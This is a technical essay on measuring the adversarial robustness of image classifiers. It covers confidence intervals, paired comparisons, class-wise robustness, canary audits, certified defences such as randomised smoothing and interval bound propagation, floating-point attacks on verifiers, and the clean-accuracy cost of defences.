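Suppose the test images are a random sample of the images a classifier could face. If a share $p$ of $n$ images survives the attacks, the standard error of robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval is $p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same formulas for tests of language models, with questions in place of images.

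| Test images | Interval at 50% accuracy | Interval at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | ±12.3 points | ±7.4 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points | ±2.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±0.6 points |

The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which images were tested. Pang and colleagues' network scored 89.5% under one of AutoAttack's four attacks, with an interval of ±0.6 points on 10,000 images, but its accuracy was zero when all four were used.

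Repeating a test on the same images doesn't make the sample larger. The 2024 purification paper reports the standard deviation over five runs, which measures how much accuracy on those 512 images varies because of randomness in the defence and the attack. Counting the runs as 2,560 separate images would give an interval of ±1.9 points at 50% accuracy. If the same images survive the attack in every run, that interval is less than half as wide as it should be. Miller found this mistake in a reading test with several questions per passage, where treating the questions as independent made the standard error a third of its correct size.

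The right method is to average each image's results over the runs and then calculate the standard error across images. Extra runs reduce the variance only up to a point. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four attempts per question halve the variance compared with one attempt, but more attempts can't reduce it below a third of its original value.

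### Compare two defences on the same images

Suppose defence A keeps 520 of 1,000 images correct under attack and defence B keeps 490. If the two teams used different images, A's lead is 3.0 ± 4.4 points, so it could easily be luck. If they used the same images, the margin depends on how often the defences disagree:

| | Mostly agree | Often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 460 | 305 |
| Only A right | 60 | 215 |
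| Only B right | 30 | 185 |
| Both wrong | 450 | 295 |
| A's lead | 3.0 ± 1.9 points | 3.0 ± 3.9 points |

Images on which both defences succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better. With $b$ images that only A gets right and $c$ that only B gets right, the standard error of the lead is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test for comparing two classifiers. The test uses the same two counts to compute $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, which exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time if the defences are equally good. The result is 10 when the defences mostly agree and 2.25 when they often disagree.

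Some papers print a margin of one standard error instead of 1.96 standard errors. A gap larger than one standard error is weak evidence of a real difference, because chance alone produces a gap that large 32% of the time, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out.

The leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking beats its MeanSparse version by 73.71% to 73.10%, or 61 images out of 10,000. Each score has an interval of about ±0.9 points, so we can't tell from the scores alone which network is more robust. The lead would be convincing if the networks' results differed on fewer than about 970 images. That is plausible, since one network is a modification of the other, but confirming it would require the results for each image.

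### What another training run would change

A paired test compares two trained networks. Showing that one training method is better than another also requires accounting for chance, because the same method produces a slightly different network each time it is run.

For ordinary adversarial training this variation is small. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a mean robust accuracy of 52.6% over five runs on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points over five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. With a standard deviation of 0.18 points, two methods trained once each could differ by about half a point by chance alone. The attack adds even less variation. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four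 random seeds on four networks and got nearly the same accuracies each time.

These figures don't hold for every method. The two TRADES runs described earlier differed by about 10 points under AutoAttack.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report a much wider spread for provable robustness. They trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. For each network, they used a verifier to try to prove, for each of 100 digits, that no change of up to 0.007 could alter the network's answer. The verifier succeeded for 54.3% of the digits on average, but the best and worst networks differed by 83 points. The standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for clean accuracy.

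Le and Cao compare this spread with eleven papers that claimed gains of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness and gave no confidence intervals. Their complaint about the missing intervals is fair, but the comparison is weak because they used ordinary training with no defence, and methods designed for provable robustness may vary much less. They also chose budgets at which proofs succeed for some digits and fail for others, where differences between networks are most visible.

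They then tested whether a seed that scores well on some inputs also scores well on new ones. Scores on the first and last 50 digits correlated at 0.966 or higher. On photographs of Mars that may contain frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. Sampling error probably explains part of the difference, since it is around 7 points with 50 images and the Mars networks differed from one another by a similar amount. Anyone who trains ten networks and keeps the best should measure its accuracy again on images not used to choose it.

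### The weakest class

Averages hide large differences between classes, and an attacker who can choose which picture to alter will choose one from the weakest class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured 67% robust accuracy on cars and 17% on cats. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, found 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats. Other teams report similar gaps. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023), for example, reports an average of 51% and 23% for the worst class.

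CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so each class figure is accurate to about 3 points and these gaps are real. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class. Zhi and colleagues measured 22.2% average accuracy there under AutoAttack and 1% in the worst class, which is one image classified correctly. If every class were equally robust, chance alone would typically put the lowest of the 100 scores at about 12%. The classes clearly do differ in robustness, but the 1% is imprecise. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) therefore reports accuracy over the worst tenth of the CIFAR-100 classes.

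Adversarial training also widens the gap between classes on unaltered pictures. Xu and colleagues found that it raised the error rate on these pictures from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats and from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. They explain this with a model of two classes whose data follow bell curves, one wider than the other.

In a one-dimensional example, an easy class is centred at −2 with standard deviation 1, and a hard class at +2 with standard deviation 2. The cut-off with the lowest average error is −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of the easy class and 12% of the hard class. If an attacker can move every point by up to 1, the centres effectively move to −1 and +1, and the best cut-off shifts to +0.24, further into the hard class. This robust cut-off lowers the average error under attack, but with no attacker present it raises the hard class's error from 12% to 19% while reducing the easy class's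 from 5% to 1%.

The same classes tend to be weak in many networks. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) rated 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks by how confidently they classify unattacked pictures of each class. Cats scored lowest in 13 networks and dogs in the other four, which suggests that these classes are weak largely because the two animals look alike.

Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust networks treat classes less equally, because the gap between the best and worst class grows with the average score. But a network with low scores for every class can't have a large gap. Their other measure of inequality, which divides by the average, mostly falls as the average score rises. It is 0.105 for the network with the highest average score and above 0.19 for all the networks with the lowest. Neither measure uses attacks, so neither replaces robust accuracy by class.

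Training can narrow the gap. Zhi and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, including *WAT* (2023), which focuses on the worst class, and their own CODAT, which gives more weight to high-loss classes. The robust accuracies below are under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Worst class, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 47.0% | 18.8% |
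| TRADES | 82.4% | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| WAT | 80.1% | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| CODAT | 80.6% | 46.6% | 32.3% |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, CODAT gains 13.5 points in the worst class but loses 0.4 points of average robust accuracy and 3.2 points of clean accuracy. Someone who looked only at average robust accuracy would rank it last. Its 1.4-point lead over WAT in the worst class is 14 images, too few to tell which is better without a paired test.

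### How many changes succeed

Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure whether one allowed change fools the classifier or nearly all of them do. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every image. Its robust accuracy would be 0%, the same as with no defence.

They propose a second measure, adversarial sparsity, which is higher when harmful changes are rarer. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm on CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

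1. Raise or lower each of the image's 3,072 colour values by the full budget, choosing each direction at random.
2. Put the values in a random order.
3. Find the smallest number $m$ such that an attacker who may reverse the changes to the first $m$ values, but must leave the rest alone, can fool the classifier.
4. Repeat from 100 random starts and average the results.

Olivier and Raj cannot try every combination, so they search with a version of PGD that holds the remaining values fixed. For the $\ell_2$ norm, they instead measure how far the attacker must turn from a random direction to find a harmful change.

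| Defence | Robust accuracy | Sparsity ($\ell_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57 |
| Fewer colour levels | 0% | 60 |
| Spatial smoothing | 0% | 78 |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 81 |
| PGD adversarial training | 47.2% | 277 |
| Stronger adversarial training, larger network | 65.8% | 202 |

An attacker needs to control about 2% of the values on an undefended network and about 9% on a PGD-trained one, even on images where the defence fails. If harmful changes were scattered at random, sparsity would fall by about one each time their number doubled, so sparsities of 57 and 277 would imply an enormous difference in that number. Real harmful changes cluster, so their number can't be reliably estimated from sparsity. Olivier and Raj give the example of a classifier that errs whenever one particular pixel gets brighter. Half of all changes would be harmful, but average sparsity could still be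 high because half the random starts would be far from a harmful change.

In the last two rows of the table, the more accurate network has the lower sparsity, probably because Olivier and Raj measure sparsity only on images where a defence fails. Suppose a defence fails on two images with sparsities of 400 and 200, an average of 300. If an improved defence succeeds on the first image, the average falls to 200, although neither image has become easier to attack. An evaluator should compare the sparsity of two defences on images where both fail.

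JPEG compression and smoothing raise sparsity under $\ell_\infty$ but not under $\ell_2$. Olivier and Raj take the $\ell_\infty$ result as evidence of real, partial protection. That may be right, but their search for harmful changes relies on gradients, so a defence that hampers the search would also appear to have fewer harmful changes. They used a differentiable version of JPEG and approximate gradients for the other methods, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

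Partial protection matters most when an attacker controls only part of the input, because an attacker who can set every pixel needs just one harmful change. Olivier and Raj agree that accuracy should remain the main measure.

### An audit with mislabelled training images

Jung and Szyller looked for weak cases by planting some in the training data. They changed the labels of a few training images, trained a defended network on the result, and tested how easily a small change to each of those images made the network predict the true label. They call the relabelled images canaries, after a method for auditing privacy.

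To choose canaries, they first train a reference network on the correct labels. For each training image that it classifies correctly, they take the margin $m(x)$, which is the true label's score minus the runner-up's, and estimate the smallest margin an attacker could leave:

$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

If the margin is 1.2 and the absolute values of its slopes sum to 50, a budget of 8/255 gives a score of 1.2 − 1.57 = −0.37, so the attacker can probably flip the label. The 500 CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest scores, 1% of the training set, serve as the canaries. Each image is unchanged but relabelled as the runner-up class, and no correctly labelled copy remains.

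They then train a new network with the defence under audit. When the network gives a canary its planted label, they run 20 steps of PGD to look for a change to the picture, within 8/255, that makes the network return the true label. The recovery rate is the share of these canaries for which PGD finds such a change.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Attack success, ordinary images | Canaries with planted label | Recovery rate |
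|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

Robust accuracy differs by 3 points, but the recovery rate differs by 27. Many canaries also returned to their true label with much less than the full perturbation budget. Under Mądry training, 61% of the canaries with the planted label did so within 4/255. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss weaknesses that the audit exposes.

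The gap between TRADES and the others is too large to be sampling error, and it persisted over three training seeds for Mądry training (88% to 91%) and TRADES (61% to 66%). The 2.5-point difference between Mądry training and MART is within the margin of error. But the recovery rates have different denominators, because the networks learned different numbers of planted labels. Recovery succeeded for 61% of all 500 canaries under Mądry training, 71% under MART and 63% under TRADES.

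The ranking also depends on the network. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-18, the recovery rates were 64%, 60% and 63%, in the order of the table. With an EfficientNet they were 93%, 95% and 99%, which puts TRADES last instead of first. Raising the share of canaries from 1% to 3% lowered MART's rate from 89% to 70%. A recovery rate therefore applies to one network and one set of canaries, and is weak evidence about a defence in general.

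#### The certified defences

Jung and Szyller ran the same audit on randomised smoothing and CROWN-IBP, two defences that come with proofs of robustness. Each defence gives an image a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the network's answer.

| Defence | Norm | Mean radius, ordinary images | Mean radius, canaries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | $\ell_2$ | 0.449 | 0.061 | 26.9% |
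| CROWN-IBP | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.046 | 0.009 | 31.7% |

No canary returned to its true label within its certified radius, so the audit found no broken guarantee. But about 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a certified radius of zero, meaning they had no guarantee.

The small radii are less worrying than they look, because Jung and Szyller chose images close to a decision boundary and gave them wrong labels, and both choices should shrink the radius. A canary's certificate also applies to its planted label, so a large radius would mean that the network was certain to keep giving the wrong answer within it.

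#### What canaries show about ordinary images

The audit pushes a picture from a wrong label to the right one, while an attacker does the reverse. A cat picture with a wrong label still looks like a cat, so pushing it back should be easy. Even when Jung and Szyller picked canaries and their wrong labels at random, the recovery rate under Mądry training was 80%, though the network had learned only 15 of the 500 wrong labels.

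Their control test supports this reading. They matched each canary to an ordinary training image of the same class with a similar score, and left that image's label unchanged. The network trained by Mądry's method gave 23.8% of these ordinary images the runner-up's label anyway, and 118 of those 119 (99.16%) returned to the true label within 8/255. The changes needed were also smaller than for the canaries, averaging 2.8/255 against 3.9/255.

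Jung and Szyller infer that easily recovered images already exist in the training data and that relabelling only makes them appear more often. That seems right, but the network already misclassifies these images, and a small change that corrects a mistake doesn't help an attacker. A more informative test would attack the matched images that the network classifies correctly, which would show directly whether the network is easier to fool on images chosen by this score than on average.

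Another of their experiments shows that the recovery rate can change a lot while the strength of the defence barely changes. They put up to ten copies of each canary into the training set. With ten copies instead of one, the network learned 60% of the planted labels rather than 25%, and the recovery rate fell from 66% to 36%, while robust accuracy fell only from 51.4% to 49.5%. The recovery rate fell because the network had memorised the wrong labels more firmly, not because it had become better at resisting attacks.

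The audit is therefore better evidence about how a training method handles mislabelled images than about how well an attacker would do against ordinary ones. It also requires control of the training, so an outsider can't run it on a finished network. To find a finished network's weak cases, an evaluator can report the smallest harmful change to each correctly classified test image, as Liang and colleagues recommend, and break the results down by class. Those figures come from correctly labelled images and from attacks that turn a correct classification into a wrong one.

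## Compare the result with a proven lower bound

Attacks give only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. A mathematical proof can set a lower one. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof rules out every harmful change within the budget. For one classifier, norm and budget,

$$\text{Certified}\ \le\ \text{Worst}\ \le\ \text{Robust}(\mathcal{A})$$

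The gap between certified accuracy and robust accuracy is the share of inputs that survived every attack but have no proof. In the ten-image example, only images 8 and 9 survived attacks A and B. Suppose a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, proves image 9 safe but gives up on image 8. Certified accuracy is then 10%, robust accuracy is 20%, and worst-case accuracy is one or the other. A stronger attack might succeed on image 8, or a stronger verifier might prove it safe.

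An undecided image can be unsafe even if a long attack fails on it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points, at a budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search found a change within that budget that made the network classify it as a 2.

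### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that decides by vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing the result. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the top label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change with an $\ell_2$ length below $R$ can alter the answer of $g$, where

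$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. In practice, evaluators assume that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, which simplifies the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The proof considers the most fragile classifier that could have produced the same votes. When an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the top label's share of the vote can fall to

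$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big)$$

With noise of 0.25 and a top-label probability of 0.9, moving the input by 0.2 can reduce that probability to 0.68. Moving it by 0.32 can reduce it to 0.5, at which point another label may win. The radius is therefore 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it works for networks of any size.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

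1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit for $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, put it into the formula. Otherwise, abstain.

About 90,300 votes out of 100,000 give a limit of 0.9. With 903 votes out of 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.28. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 gives a radius of no more than 0.95 at this noise level. The 0.1% chance of error applies to each image separately, so a test of 10,000 images could contain up to ten wrong certificates on average. That hardly affects certified accuracy, but it could matter to someone who relies on a single certificate.

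### What the radius means in the usual test

The radius of 0.32 limits the $\ell_2$ length of a change, while the usual CIFAR-10 test allows an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the same amount $c$ makes a change of length $c\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55.4c$. The certificate therefore covers every $\ell_\infty$ change up to

$$\frac{0.32}{55.4}\approx 0.0058\approx\frac{1.5}{255}$$

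This is less than a fifth of the usual budget. Covering 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74, which would require about four trillion unanimous votes per image with noise of 0.25. More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it makes the images harder to classify.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports the following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. The classifier uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy of the input, then takes a majority vote over a large pretrained network's predictions.

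| Noise | Radius 0 (no attack) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 7.3% |

A radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover the usual budget of 8/255, so this classifier has a guarantee at that budget on only about 7% of the images. Sun and colleagues' method, which picks a noise level for each image, raises that to 8.8%. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 needs a radius of only 0.43, and at the lowest noise level the classifier has a guarantee at that budget on at least 57% of the images.

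The converted guarantee is weaker for larger pictures. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues list 64.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 for this kind of classifier, up from the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019. But a 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers an $\ell_\infty$ change of only a third of one level, while the RobustBench test for ImageNet allows four levels.

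### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) handles $\ell_\infty$ changes directly. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, one layer at a time. If a layer's inputs have ranges with centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, and the layer multiplies them by weights $W$ and adds $b$, the output ranges have

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

Here $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and IBP applies it to both ends of each range.

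Consider a picture with two pixels, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$, and a budget of 0.1. The attacker can put $x_1$ anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and $x_2$ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. Two neurons feed into $m$, the lead of the correct label over the only other one:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad m=h_1-h_2-0.3$$

| Quantity | Value without attack | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
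| $h_1$ | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| $h_2$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $m$ | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 1.2 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.9 |

The lead is positive over its whole range, so no allowed change can alter the label. The calculation covers infinitely many pictures but takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The bound of 0.1 is too pessimistic, though, because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which needs $x_1=0.5$, with the highest $h_2$, which needs $x_1=0.7$. The lowest lead an attacker can reach is 0.3. If the network subtracted 0.45 instead of 0.3 at the end, IBP would give a lowest lead of −0.05 and prove nothing, although the true lowest lead would be 0.15.

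The proof succeeds if the verifier treats $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.7 as separate cases, because IBP then gives a lowest lead of 0.05 in each. Complete verifiers keep splitting in this way, a procedure called branch and bound, until they find a proof or a counterexample or run out of time. The computation can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the classifier. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists published results for a CIFAR-10 network whose certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255 is 51.4% with a fast incomplete verifier and 63.2% with a complete one.

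Training can make the simple bounds much tighter. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep IBP's lower bound on the lead high. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP alone then certified 31.6% of images, and a solver that needs far more computation raised this only to 32.0%.

### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network has a known limit $K$ on how fast its output can change as the input moves. Suppose the sign of the output decides between two classes. If the output is 0.4 and $K$ is 1, no input change with an $\ell_2$ length below 0.4 can flip the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such a certificate requires only a single run of the network. Unlike a smoothing certificate, it has no statistical error.

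$K$ is hard to keep small. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid limit for the whole network, but ten layers with a limit of 2 each give 1,024, which would shrink the radius from 0.4 to 0.0004. Designers therefore use layers that never stretch distances. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters. These networks improved on the certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.

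### Certified and attacked scores for the same networks

In *CTBENCH* (ICML 2025), Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) attacked and certified the same networks at the same $\ell_\infty$ budgets. All the networks have the same small design. MTL-IBP is a training method that mixes the losses from IBP and PGD, and EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
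|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD adversarial training | 88.7% | about 0% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD adversarial training | 78.7% | about 0% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 79.0% | about 0% | 42.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 27.7% | 28.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD adversarial training | 46.8% | about 0% | 33.2% |

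The MTL-IBP network's worst-case accuracy at 8/255 is between 35.4% and 36.0%, so further attacks could lower the measured figure by at most 0.6 points. The EDAC network's worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from about 0% to 42.5%.

A network can be robust even if its certified accuracy is near zero. Mao and colleagues tried to certify the first ten images for each adversarially trained network, and the verifier timed out on every image after 1,000 seconds. Ten failures are still compatible with a verifier that would succeed on up to about a quarter of all images. The long record of failed attacks on adversarial training suggests that these networks' true worst-case accuracy is much nearer to their accuracy under attack than to their certified accuracy. If so, the PGD-trained network at 2/255 is more robust than the MTL-IBP one, but someone who needs a guarantee would still have to choose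 MTL-IBP.

In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues searched more widely for good training settings. Their best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 64.5% at 2/255 and 35.4% at 8/255, almost the same as Mao and colleagues' figures, although clean accuracy improved in some cases. On Tiny ImageNet they reached 30.7%. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen little since Gowal and colleagues reached 32.0% in 2018, and Kaulen and colleagues describe performance at large budgets as stalled.

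Even these scores somewhat overestimate accuracy on new images, because researchers in this field commonly use test set results to choose training settings. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose the settings, the test results were nearly always worse. The certificates are still valid for the images that have them.

At small budgets, smoothing is competitive with IBP. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits earlier work with achieving state-of-the-art $\ell_\infty$ guarantees by converting $\ell_2$ ones. The smoothing classifier with 57% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is slightly behind the best IBP networks at 2/255, but its clean accuracy is 86.6%, compared with about 80% for theirs. The smoothing classifier also uses a much larger network. At 8/255, smoothing's certified accuracy of 7%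 to 9% is far below IBP's 35%.

The best attack-based score on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 73.71%, is about twice the best certified score. The two scores come from different networks, so they do not give upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of either one.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes named in it, so a proof for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 2/255 guarantees nothing about a rotated picture or a sticker. A certificate can also hold for a wrong label, as it did for the canaries.

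Certified accuracy describes only the test images, so each new image needs its own certificate. In 2019, certifying one image by smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting an ImageNet label from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

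Complete verification also takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked first. The loss of clean accuracy is harder to avoid. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues' network design reaches a clean accuracy of 91.3% with ordinary training, but only 54.3% with MTL-IBP at 8/255.

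### When rounding breaks the proof

Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round the result of every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used the difference to break certificates from a complete verifier called MIPVerify. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken a certified picture until the verifier can only just prove it robust.
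2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the correct label's lead closest to zero.
3. Make random changes of less than a millionth of the brightness range until rounding errors tip the answer.

They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five ways of computing the same network, and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. The success rate varied with the software, and a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 counterexamples. A certificate that holds on one machine may therefore fail on another.

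The attack needs a picture at the edge of what the verifier can prove. The largest lead that the random changes overcame was 0.00032, so rounding probably has little effect on certified accuracy over ordinary test images. The danger is greater when an attacker supplies the network. Jia and Rinard chose a network's weights so that CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified an answer that they could then change. A company that accepts outside models because they come with a certificate could be fooled in this way.

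Claiming a slightly smaller budget than the one proved, such as 0.09999 instead of 0.1, does not guarantee robustness, because the rounding error has no known limit. A sound verifier has to allow for rounding both in its own calculations and in the software that runs the network. Another solution is to restrict the network to coarse values so that rounding errors cannot accumulate.

Evaluators can also check the code by attacking the certified images. Robust accuracy allows for some failures, but Jung and Szyller point out that one counterexample inside a certified radius disproves that certificate.

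## Weigh the gain against the costs of the defence

A defence with high robust accuracy can still be a bad choice, because most defences make a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs and increase the computation needed to train or run it. Papers usually report the defended model's clean accuracy, but readers also need an undefended model's clean accuracy to see how much the defence reduced it. Bunzel added that comparison for 186 models from four RobustBench rankings.

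### How much clean accuracy defended models lose

The table compares the average defended model with three undefended baselines: the most accurate published model, the median published model, and a network with the same or a similar architecture. The last three columns give the shortfall in percentage points.

| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Best model | Median model | Matched architecture |
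|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |

These averages include some old and weak defences, but even the ten most robust models in each ranking trail the best undefended model by 5.7 to 21.2 points on average.

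The right baseline depends on the question. Someone choosing a classifier should compare the defended model with the best undefended one they have the resources to train and run, since that is the model they would give up. To find out what adversarial training does to a network, the comparison should be with an undefended network that has the same architecture and training data.

The gap to the best model is too large for that second purpose. The best ImageNet model, CoCa, learned from huge collections of images and text, while 29 of the 30 defended ImageNet models used no extra data. Bunzel also calculated gaps to models listed as using no extra data, but the best accuracy on that list is still CoCa's 91.0%, so the labels look unreliable.

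The architecture-matched gap can also mislead, because for 94 models Bunzel found no published accuracy for an undefended network of the same architecture and used a related one. The stand-in for the large WideResNet-70-16 is a much smaller network with 95.34% accuracy, so the comparison probably understates how much accuracy the defence loses. The top $\ell_2$ model scores 0.17 points above this baseline. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

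The cleanest comparison is between two versions of the same network, trained with and without the defence. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, reported 95.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 84.9% with TRADES. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found a drop from 93.8% to 83.5% with adversarial training. Both losses are about 10 points, somewhat more than Bunzel's average of 7.6, perhaps because a quarter of the models in that ranking had extra training data.

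### Whether the loss is inevitable

On some tasks, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred slightly to the label's side of zero.

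Suppose there are 900 weak features, each centred 0.1 away from zero. One weak feature is right only 54% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 moves the centres to 0.1 on the wrong side of zero, so the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change is too small to flip the strong feature.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attacker. To reach 99% on ordinary inputs, it has to do well on the 5% where the strong feature is wrong, and side with the weak features on at least four fifths of them. But an attacked input looks just like one of these, so the classifier will usually side with the weak features there too, and be wrong. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and clean accuracy is $1-\delta$, then

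$$\text{Robust}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

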